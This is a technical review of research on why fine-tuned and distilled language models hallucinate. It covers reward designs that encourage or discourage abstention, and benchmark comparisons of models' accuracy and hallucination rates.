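| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Both remedies preserved more of the known facts than standard SFT. Self-distillation caused no visible loss of quality, while training only the attention layers lowered the AlpacaEval score by about three points. But the differences are small. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the 7.4-point drop is about 17 questions, and AlpacaEval scores can vary by a point or two between runs.

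All three drops are measured from a peak of 86.9%, the standard SFT model's score after its third pass. Its recall had improved until then and fell in the fourth and fifth passes. Taori and colleagues trained the original Alpaca for three passes. A developer who stopped there would have had a model that recalled known facts at least as well as the models trained with either remedy did at the end. Even after five passes, standard SFT left recall only 2.6 points below the base model's. On this evidence, ordinary instruction data can damage stored facts, but the damage is modest, and stopping training at the right point may avoid most of it.

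### Whether the lost facts are really gone

A model that no longer gives the right answer may still have the fact stored. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy when they gave it the same answers as options to choose from.

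A follow-up check covered 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. On 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for the marking scheme, which required an exact match. When shown four solved examples, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the length and format of answers rather than from guessing or damaged facts, though some answers were plainly wrong.

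This explanation fits Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment less well, because their training and test questions had the same format, and accuracy stayed high when they trained only on known facts. But they also accept that interference may disrupt the model's access to a fact without erasing it. Dang and colleagues' remedy of ending training with known facts suggests the same, because it restored accuracy even on kinds of fact that the final examples did not cover. That would be hard to explain if those facts had been erased.

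Which kind of loss occurs may depend on how long the model is trained. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a quick change in a model's outputs from a much slower drift in its internal representations. After the outputs change but before the drift has gone far, the model no longer shows an ability that other prompts can still bring out. Eventually the drift destroys the representations that support that ability. The study concerns training on restricted data in general, but it would explain why a few examples in the prompt can sometimes undo an apparent loss.

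Chen and colleagues also tried a form of self-distillation, in which the model was trained to match the original model's probabilities on Wikipedia text while it learned the medical task. This raised accuracy on the full TriviaQA test from 44.0% to 51.6%, still well short of the original 65.0%. Ordinary training on the same text lowered accuracy to 32.9%, so the benefit came from the original model's probabilities rather than the extra text. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method made almost no difference.

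### Lost facts and guesses are different errors

The evidence for a habit and the evidence for interference conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model that starts placing Milan in Greece, for example, has lost a fact. Schulman's claim concerns questions that the model could never answer, such as a stranger's birthday, so inventing an answer doesn't involve losing a fact.

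Interference is a good explanation for why a model's reliable answer about Milan becomes wrong after fine-tuning. It does little to explain why a model invents a birthday for a person it knows nothing about, since the model had no correct answer before fine-tuning for another fact to override. A habit of guessing accounts for the invented birthday, but a readiness to answer doesn't by itself make a reliable answer wrong. Both explanations may therefore be right, each for a different kind of error.

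The remedies should be judged separately for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues show that self-distillation and freezing layers protect known facts, but they did not test whether either makes a model more likely to abstain when it has no answer. If the base model always guesses, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it would preserve the guessing.

Some results fit both explanations. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, "I don't know" labels protected the model during long training. These labels gave the model examples of abstaining, but they also meant it didn't have to store new facts.

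### An experiment that would separate them

A clear test would start with an assistant that already abstains on many questions it can't answer. Before training, researchers would question it repeatedly and set aside two groups of test questions, those it reliably gets right and those it never gets right. They would then fine-tune copies on different facts. Every copy would see the same number of "I don't know" examples, all for questions the assistant can't answer, because a training set without such examples could remove the abstentions by itself.

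The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Facts added to the training data | Interference: accuracy on known questions | Habit: abstention on never-known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Unknown facts about ordinary names | Falls | Falls |
| Unknown facts about random identifiers | Barely changes | Falls, unless the habit is limited to identifiers |
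| Unknown facts about ordinary names, with only a small part of the attention layers trained | Barely changes | Falls |

The last row is the most informative because such training prevents the model from storing many new facts but still lets it learn how to respond. If the model kept its known facts but stopped abstaining, the two errors would have separate causes. If it still knew those facts and still abstained, the likely cause of both errors would be storing new facts, not merely seeing them answered. Self-distillation would be less useful here because the earlier copy already abstains, so the penalty would tend to preserve its abstentions along with its facts.

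Researchers would also have to record wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, does this by measuring both what a model knows and how often it abstains when it doesn't give a correct answer. The abstention rate alone wouldn't separate the two errors, because it would fall both when the model guessed at a question it used to decline and when it gave a wrong answer to one it used to get right. Researchers would therefore have to sort the questions by what the model knew before fine-tuning.

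## Whether later training repairs the errors

Alpaca's training ended with SFT, but most assistants now go through preference training and reinforcement learning afterwards. If those stages teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know something, a habit of guessing learned from a teacher's answers matters much less. Goldberg and Schulman both expected reinforcement learning to help in this way, but the best-known early experiment seemed to show the opposite.

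### The awkward result from InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

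In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* published scores for all three models, averaged over several model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The model trained only to copy human answers made things up less than half as often as the one then trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues give a rate of 21% for the final models, which makes the gap larger. A commenter cited this comparison against Goldberg's essay.

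However, the first row covers only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, in which the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the prompt. The contractors marked any addition as a hallucination. Goldberg had expected SFT to be safe for such tasks, because the prompt supplies the information, and the fall from 41.4% to 7.8% supports him. The later rise shows that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to add information that wasn't in the prompt, but we can't tell how either model would have answered questions about facts it had never learned.

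Answer length may also have contributed, since a short summary has less room for made-up details. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was giving very short or degenerate replies.

The second row suggests the opposite. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SFT did not improve this score, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled it. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, those trained with reinforcement learning tended to give an uninformative reply rather than a confident falsehood, and did so better than GPT-3. But TruthfulQA isn't a test of obscure facts either, since a model's training data may well have included both the misconception and the correction.

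The reward is the most likely reason for the mixed results. It was based on which answer a contractor would prefer, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time, even though some contained made-up details. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so whether it corrects guessing depends on how guesses are scored.

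### When a reward makes abstention worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points if it answers. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, answering is worthwhile when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, its confidence must be at least 75%, and with c = 9, at least 90%. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worthwhile.

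A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to discourage the wildest guesses. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. A student that picks a birthday at random has one chance in 365 of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. If it has a 10% chance of guessing a person's occupation, the penalty has to exceed 1/9 of a point. Discouraging guesses about facts the student half knows takes larger penalties, which also suppress some correct answers.

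This assumes that whoever awards the points can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose a rater catches only a share d of the false answers and gives the rest full marks. Answering then pays if

p > 1 − 1 / (d(1 + c)).

With c = 3, the threshold is 75% if a rater catches every error, 50% if they catch half, and zero if they catch a quarter. At zero, the model goes back to guessing at everything. Preference training that relies on raters like the crowd workers in the Berkeley experiments could therefore easily reward the confident style that SFT taught.

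### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the field uses c = 0. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

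A developer who compares two versions of a model on such tests will therefore choose the one that guesses over an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers directly trains the model to guess. Phi-4's developers ran into this problem when their model's SimpleQA score fell after it learned to refuse.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same threshold as above, with t in place of c/(1 + c). (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want this added to the established tests, because a few dedicated hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing. With the threshold stated, one model could in principle do best at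 every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later made the case against accuracy-based tests in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The proof shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly real models respond to it. Developers can counter it by adding abstention examples, as Meta and Microsoft did. But some evidence suggests that the usual later stages can make a model's estimates of its own uncertainty less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pre-training and less closely after reinforcement learning.

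### Rewarding three outcomes instead of two

In *TruthRL*, a study from Meta, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the reward changes the model's behavior. They gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. For comparison, they trained other models with a two-way reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

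Their method has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.375 and the abstention scores 0, so training makes abstaining more likely. Under the two-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the abstention scores −1, so training makes it less likely. Both rewards reinforce the right answers most strongly.

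Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on it and three others. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a search tool, so it had to rely on stored knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
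| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

As the critics predicted, SFT on correct answers stopped the assistant from abstaining, which it had previously done on about one question in seven. It also got fewer questions right, perhaps partly because it had learned to give bare answers. When Wei and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, including some traces that ended in "I don't know", it got 31.7% right but still abstained only 11.5% of the time.

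Reinforcement learning with the two-way reward eliminated abstention just as completely. It raised the number of right answers but made guessing worse, so adding reinforcement learning to a pipeline does not fix the problem by itself.

The third and fifth rows are the most useful to compare. For the third, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right, which is close to the repeated questioning that others use to fit training data to a student. The resulting model abstained almost as often as the fifth row's model, which was trained by reinforcement learning with the three-way reward. But when it did answer, it was right no more often than the original assistant, so its abstentions did little to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The reinforcement-trained model was much better at choosing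 which questions to abstain on. Per hundred questions, it gave only about one fewer right answer and nearly 33 fewer wrong ones.

Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, with a higher cost. Wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and right ones from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The study's main results, a 28.9% reduction in hallucinations and a 21.1% gain in truthfulness, come from Llama with a search tool. Both are percentage-point differences from the results with the two-way reward. Wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%, while right answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4%. The truthfulness score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so avoiding a wrong answer raises it by as much as losing a right one lowers it.

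### What the reward needs to work

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions a reward of +1 on questions they had marked as unknown using their 256 samples. This didn't help. With a search tool, the average truthfulness score was 23.2, compared with 25.6 for the plain three-way reward. The result is consistent with Goldberg's argument that trainers using reinforcement learning don't need to find out in advance what a model knows.

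The accuracy of the marking mattered far more. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged answers with a program that looked for an exact match, the trained model learned to abstain on nearly every CRAG question. It answered 3.6% wrongly and almost none correctly. This happened because answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being marked right is above 50%. If the program accepts only a share v of the right answers, that chance is pv, where p is the chance that the answer is right. Once v falls below a half, abstaining is better even when the model is certain of the answer.

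Preference training reduced wrong answers less than reinforcement learning with the three-way reward, which left 18.8% of answers wrong. DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs, still with a search tool, left 51.1% wrong, compared with 54.1% for the untrained assistant. Refreshing the pairs with the model's latest answers lowered the share to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

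The experiment only partly answers the question about copied answers, for two reasons. First, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already abstained sometimes, so training could reward those abstentions. A student model straight after Alpaca-style training might never abstain, which is the difficulty Goldberg foresaw. Second, the questions had short answers that a judge could mark as right or wrong. A biography with fifteen true claims and ten false ones can't be classified simply as right, wrong or an abstention.

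### OLMo 3 after each stage

OLMo 3 provides evidence on longer answers because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Becker and colleagues tested the 7B assistant version on their sets of 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu subjects.

| Stage | Biographies: supported | Number | Refusals | WildHalu: supported | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
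| SFT | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 | 77.9% | 6,939 | 7 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 | 76.6% | 7,566 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 | 78.5% | 7,235 | 29 |

On biographies, the later training stages appear to repair many of the errors. Based on the percentages, false claims fell from about 10,500 after SFT to 6,200 after DPO and 4,500 at the end, while supported claims rose slightly. Most of the new refusals appeared during DPO, before any reinforcement learning.

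Refusing to write about obscure people raises the percentage of supported claims even if the remaining biographies are no better. The SFT model wrote about 31 claims per biography. If it had declined the 200 people it knew least about, its supported share could have reached at most 50%, so refusals could in principle account for DPO's whole gain in that percentage. But the DPO model's 300 biographies averaged 17.4 supported claims, and the SFT model would have averaged only 15.5 even if all its supported claims had been about those 300 people. The DPO model must therefore have stated more true facts about the people it did describe, either because it recalled more or because it wrote about them at greater length.

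The later stages changed almost nothing on WildHalu. The final model refused only 29 subjects and made roughly 2,000 false claims, about as many as the SFT model. Most WildHalu subjects are familiar enough that the model can say a good deal that is true, and its errors are mixed in with the accurate statements. The later stages taught OLMo 3 to decline when it knew very little about a person, but not to leave a doubtful sentence out of an otherwise sound answer.

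Becker and colleagues did not study why DPO had this effect. The assistant's DPO data may have paired answers from a strong Qwen model with answers from a much smaller one, as the reasoning version's did. If so, the stronger model may have declined some requests where the smaller one invented an answer. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because Qwen 3 Instruct refused to write nearly half of the same biographies.

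Fixing the training answers in advance gave results comparable to those of later training. Starting from the same base model, Recall Rewrite reached 82.7% on WildHalu with SFT alone, above all three official checkpoints. On biographies, it scored between the DPO model and the final model. Becker and colleagues did not apply preference training or reinforcement learning to their models, so it is unknown whether combining the two approaches would work better than either alone.

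### Factual errors in reasoning models

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, so it leaves factual recall largely untrained. Kalai and colleagues give two examples. DeepSeek-R1 could reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out, while DeepSeek-V3 got the count wrong in all ten attempts. But when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, R1 invented one and said he wrote it at Harvard in 2005, when he had written it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Longer reasoning helped R1 count letters, but it could not recover a title the model did not know.

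OpenAI's reasoning models, which also went through reinforcement learning, have shown the same weakness. In one 2025 evaluation, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and the smaller o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

Models trained only to copy reasoning traces start with low factual accuracy. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *KnowRL* that DeepSeek's distilled 32B student scored 6.64% on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The distilled 7B student was right on only 1.92% of the questions it attempted. They argue that a student copying a teacher's traces learns the pattern of the reasoning without any check on the facts in it, and that a small early error can grow as the trace continues.

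They compared the 7B student with Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, which another company made by giving that same distilled model further reinforcement learning. Skywork's model scored 5.19%. This is the closest the study comes to comparing distillation alone with a fuller pipeline, and the result favours the fuller one, but the evidence is weak. Both models were wrong on about 95% or more of the questions they attempted, and the scores don't reflect how often each one abstained. Skywork's model also solved only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, against five for the distilled student, so the test settings may not have suited it.

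Ren and colleagues then tried to repair both models by rewarding facts in their reasoning. A program split each reasoning trace into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. A correct final answer scored 2 points. A wrong answer scored between −1 and 0, rising with the number of supported claims and reaching 0 at 15 claims.

The distilled student's SimpleQA score rose to 4.56%, but ordinary SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1 had already brought it to 4.12%. Skywork's model fell from 5.19% to 4.58%. Scores on the reasoning tests rose or fell slightly. The reward's design may explain the weak result. It has no separate value for abstaining, so an honest "I don't know" counts as a failure to answer correctly. The credit for claims also depends only on how many are supported, so a trace with 15 true claims and 30 false ones earns as much as one with 15 true claims and no errors.

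### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token, repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer, which may be wrong.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer without writing anything. At each position, it calculates the probability it would have given to the token the student chose.
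3. Each token receives the score log p_T − log p_S, where p_T is the teacher's probability for it and p_S the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and the student then writes new answers.

Suppose the student gives "54" a probability of 0.4 and writes "7 × 8 = 54". If the teacher gives "54" a probability of 0.001, that token's score is −6.0, while the harmless tokens before it score close to zero.

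Averaged over the student's answers, these scores are the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = E[log p_S(y | x) − log p_T(y | x)], with y drawn from p_S.

Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T). SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the forward divergence, KL(p_T ‖ p_S), with the answers drawn from the teacher. The difference matters when the student can't match the teacher's distribution. SFT penalises the student most for giving a low probability to answers the teacher would produce, while the reverse divergence penalises it most for producing answers the teacher would almost never produce.

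The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so developers mostly use it with open teachers or their own.

### Whether it removes the mismatch

The birthday example at first suggests that later training might repair the errors. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 98% to the right date, 1% to "I don't know", and the remaining 1% to the 364 wrong dates combined. The student has no idea which date is right. Under SFT, as before, it imitates the teacher best by saying "I don't know" equally often, 1% of the time.

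Under the reverse divergence, the best student gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across all the people it can't tell apart. Any particular date is wrong for almost everyone, so its geometric mean is tiny, about 0.003%. All 365 dates together come to about 1%. "I don't know" also has a geometric mean of 1%, because the teacher gives it the same modest probability every time. The student therefore abstains on about half the questions. If a is the teacher's probability of abstaining and w its total probability for wrong dates, the student's rate of abstention is roughly

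a / (a + w).

A teacher that assigns wrong dates a total probability of only 0.01% would produce a student that abstains 99% of the time. A teacher that assigns more probability to wrong dates than to "I don't know" would produce a student that mostly guesses. A better-informed teacher makes the problem worse under SFT, but it could help here, provided that it still assigns a reasonable probability to "I don't know."

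In practice, the student may not get this benefit. The calculation assumes that the penalty for a wrong date counts against the decision to name a date at all, but in the simplest versions of the method, each token's score affects only that token. When the student begins "She was born on", it incurs no penalty, because the teacher would begin the same way. The penalty arrives only at the date, where the student has no basis for choosing one date over another and it is too late to abstain gracefully. The opening words don't depend on knowledge the student lacks, so the student matches the teacher there and abstains 1% of the time, as it would after SFT. Carrying later penalties back to earlier tokens would fix this but would make training noisier. The student must also sometimes write "I don't know" for training to reinforce that answer.

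On-policy distillation should damage stored facts less than SFT does, whichever version developers use. SFT pushes the student towards an unknown date every time that date appears in the data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and will name the right date only once in 365 attempts, so it gets few strong pushes towards storing a fact it doesn't have. If interference from new facts makes a model misplace Milan, such errors should be less common with on-policy distillation.

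The teacher still scores each answer against its own knowledge. It gives high scores to a correct date even if the student guessed it, and to sentences that lead up to specific details the student can't supply. In a biography, this could preserve the fluent, detailed style that causes the errors. The method is therefore likely to reduce the mismatch but not remove it. Developers could combine it with a three-way reward for the finished answer, which would penalise the decision to give a date, as well as the date itself, when the date is wrong.

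## How the harm of confident errors weighs against the gains

A user who asks a model a factual question may get a right answer, a wrong answer or an admission that it doesn't know. Whether copying a stronger model is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and how much a wrong answer harms the user. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that counts all three outcomes.

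### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. An automated question writer drew them from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The tested models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident, on the grounds that abstaining is better than being wrong.

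One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it would have to check a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, with N questions in total. Then

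accuracy A = c / N,

hallucination rate H = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. There are N − c of those questions, so the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is

i / N = H × (1 − A).

A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors, if it answers most questions correctly. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers but had the better net score, about −6 against −10.

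In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an odd consequence of this, which is that a model that abstained on everything would score zero and would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### Two Kimi models compared

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 show why the rates need to be combined. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both on the first version of AA-Omniscience and published their accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

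| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 28% |
| Abstained or partly right, of all questions | 41% | 26% |
| Right, of all right and wrong answers | 56% | 63% |
| Net score | 6 | 18 |

K3, the newer model, answers more questions correctly than K2.6 but gives wrong answers about as often. If it had kept K2.6's hallucination rate, it would have answered only 21% of the questions wrongly. Instead, it abstained less, which offset the reduction in errors that its greater knowledge could have brought.

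K3 is still the better source for most purposes. Per hundred questions, it gives 13 more right answers and between one and two more wrong ones than K2.6. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones is better off with K2.6 only if a wrong answer does more than roughly nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That multiple is very approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

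The hallucination rate had fallen between two earlier models in the same family. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gives a rate of 65% for K2.5 and 39% for K2.6. If the two had the same accuracy, the share of questions answered wrongly would have fallen from about 44% to 26%. Moonshot evidently reduced guessing substantially in K2.6, then lost some of that improvement in K3.

### Where open models stand

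In April 2026, the best open-weight models were well behind the closed ones on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives net scores of −10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and 6 for Kimi K2.6. The leading closed models scored between 20 and 33. K3 came close to that range in July, with a score of 18. On the company's general index in April, the same three open models were only 3 to 8 points behind, so their factual reliability lagged more than their overall ability.

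These scores can't be compared with current ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most scores fell as a result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by the open-weight model LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

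Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate must therefore be around 57%, about seven times that of LFM3-1.7B. The small model's rate of 8% means that it answers at most 8% of all questions wrongly, so it also makes fewer errors in total, but it does this by answering very few questions.

Moonshot describes its current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its Kimi website as a version of K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Both models should therefore have learned much the same facts in pre-training. Testing them on the same version of AA-Omniscience would show how much the extra training changed the model's tendency to guess.

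### Small models that seldom guess

LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, is good evidence that a model with little knowledge need not guess often. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) compares it with other small open models on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. The second and last columns below are calculated from the company's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, of all right and wrong answers |
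|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7% | 7% | 7% | 52% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 9% | 14% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13% | 41% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16% | 73% | 86% | 18% |

Qwen3.5 4B answers more than twice as many questions correctly as LFM3-1.7B but gives eleven times as many wrong answers. A user who relied on it for facts of this kind would get more than four wrong answers for every correct one. Liquid AI chose which rivals to include, but the public questions are a fair sample of the whole test. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models.

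LFM3-1.7B's record is less impressive than its hallucination rate suggests. It declines most questions it can't answer, but only about half of the answers it does give are right. A lower hallucination rate would not necessarily be better. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B at 1% on the first version, a rate that a model could also achieve by declining almost every question.

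A model's readiness to guess can change greatly while its knowledge stays nearly the same, as two versions of a Liquid AI model show. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, which reproduces the developer's results, reports that accuracy rose only from 7.3% in the LFM2 version to 8.7% in the LFM2.5 version. The hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%, so wrong answers fell from about 86% of all questions to 33%. The newer version reasons before it answers, and it had more pre-training and a large amount of reinforcement learning, any of which could have caused the change.

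### Why the scores don't settle the dispute over copying

None of this shows how synthetic instruction data affected these models. Most developers don't disclose their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's guessing comes from a teacher's answers, pre-training or the rewards used later. Moonshot also increased the model's size from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters between K2.6 and K3. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that larger models tend to be more accurate but not always more reliable, which would fit the change from K2.6 to K3 whatever data Moonshot used.

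LFM3-1.7B finished training with a low hallucination rate, so a very large amount of SFT doesn't always leave a model with a high one. Its SFT stage used 1.75 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as many as OLMo 3's, and Liquid AI followed it with reinforcement learning. SFT may still have made the model guess, with the later stages correcting it.

### What confident errors do to people

A wrong answer does most harm when the user believes it. In the Berkeley experiments, crowd workers mistook ChatGPT's style for its accuracy, but they were comparing answers rather than deciding whether to rely on one. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested reliance more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), where participants read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

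People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more realistic and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The results suggest that when a student copies its teacher's tone, users lose a useful cue. A teacher that knows an answer has good reason to sound sure, but if the student sounds equally sure about everything, users can't tell from its wording which answers to check. Training on long, detailed answers may make this worse, because the student learns to write the kind of explanation that raises people's confidence whether or not it is correct.

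Expressing uncertainty also changes how people use a system's answers. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. This seems to be because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect.

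Both experiments used short questions with nothing serious at stake for the participants. A patient with a real symptom might check more carefully, or might be more anxious to believe a definite answer. Still, the experiments show that the harm from errors depends on how they are presented as well as how often they occur. AA-Omniscience counts a wrong answer the same whether the model hedges it or states it flatly.

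### Specialised models in medicine

Developers have fine-tuned many open models for medicine, where users often can't check the answer. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a 2025 study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared general-purpose models with medical ones, including MedGemma, Google's family of open models. About 77% of the typical general-purpose model's responses were free of hallucinations, compared with about 51% for the typical medical model.

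Extra training on medical text had therefore not made the specialised models more truthful than their rivals. But the general-purpose group included much larger closed models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so researchers can't conclude from this comparison that specialisation caused the errors. To find out, they would have to test each medical model against the model its developers started from.

In the same study, physicians who reviewed the remaining errors traced most of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and fewer to missing knowledge. Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced hallucinations. If that holds for small open models too, training them on good reasoning traces could prevent some medical errors, even though the facts they copy cause others.

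### Whether search makes stored knowledge matter less

Defenders of copying respond to all these figures by pointing out that AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, whereas a deployed assistant can look things up. They argue that if the facts come from a search engine, a student model needs only the skill of finding and using them, and imitation is best at passing on skills.

Liquid AI's results give this some support. LFM3-1.7B scored 37% and Qwen3.5 9B scored 38% on a set of questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests whether a model can find answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The scores were close even though the Qwen model is nearly six times as large and has about twice as much stored knowledge.

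Other results from the same source show that search does not help every model. The table lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, alongside hallucination rates on the public AA-Omniscience questions.

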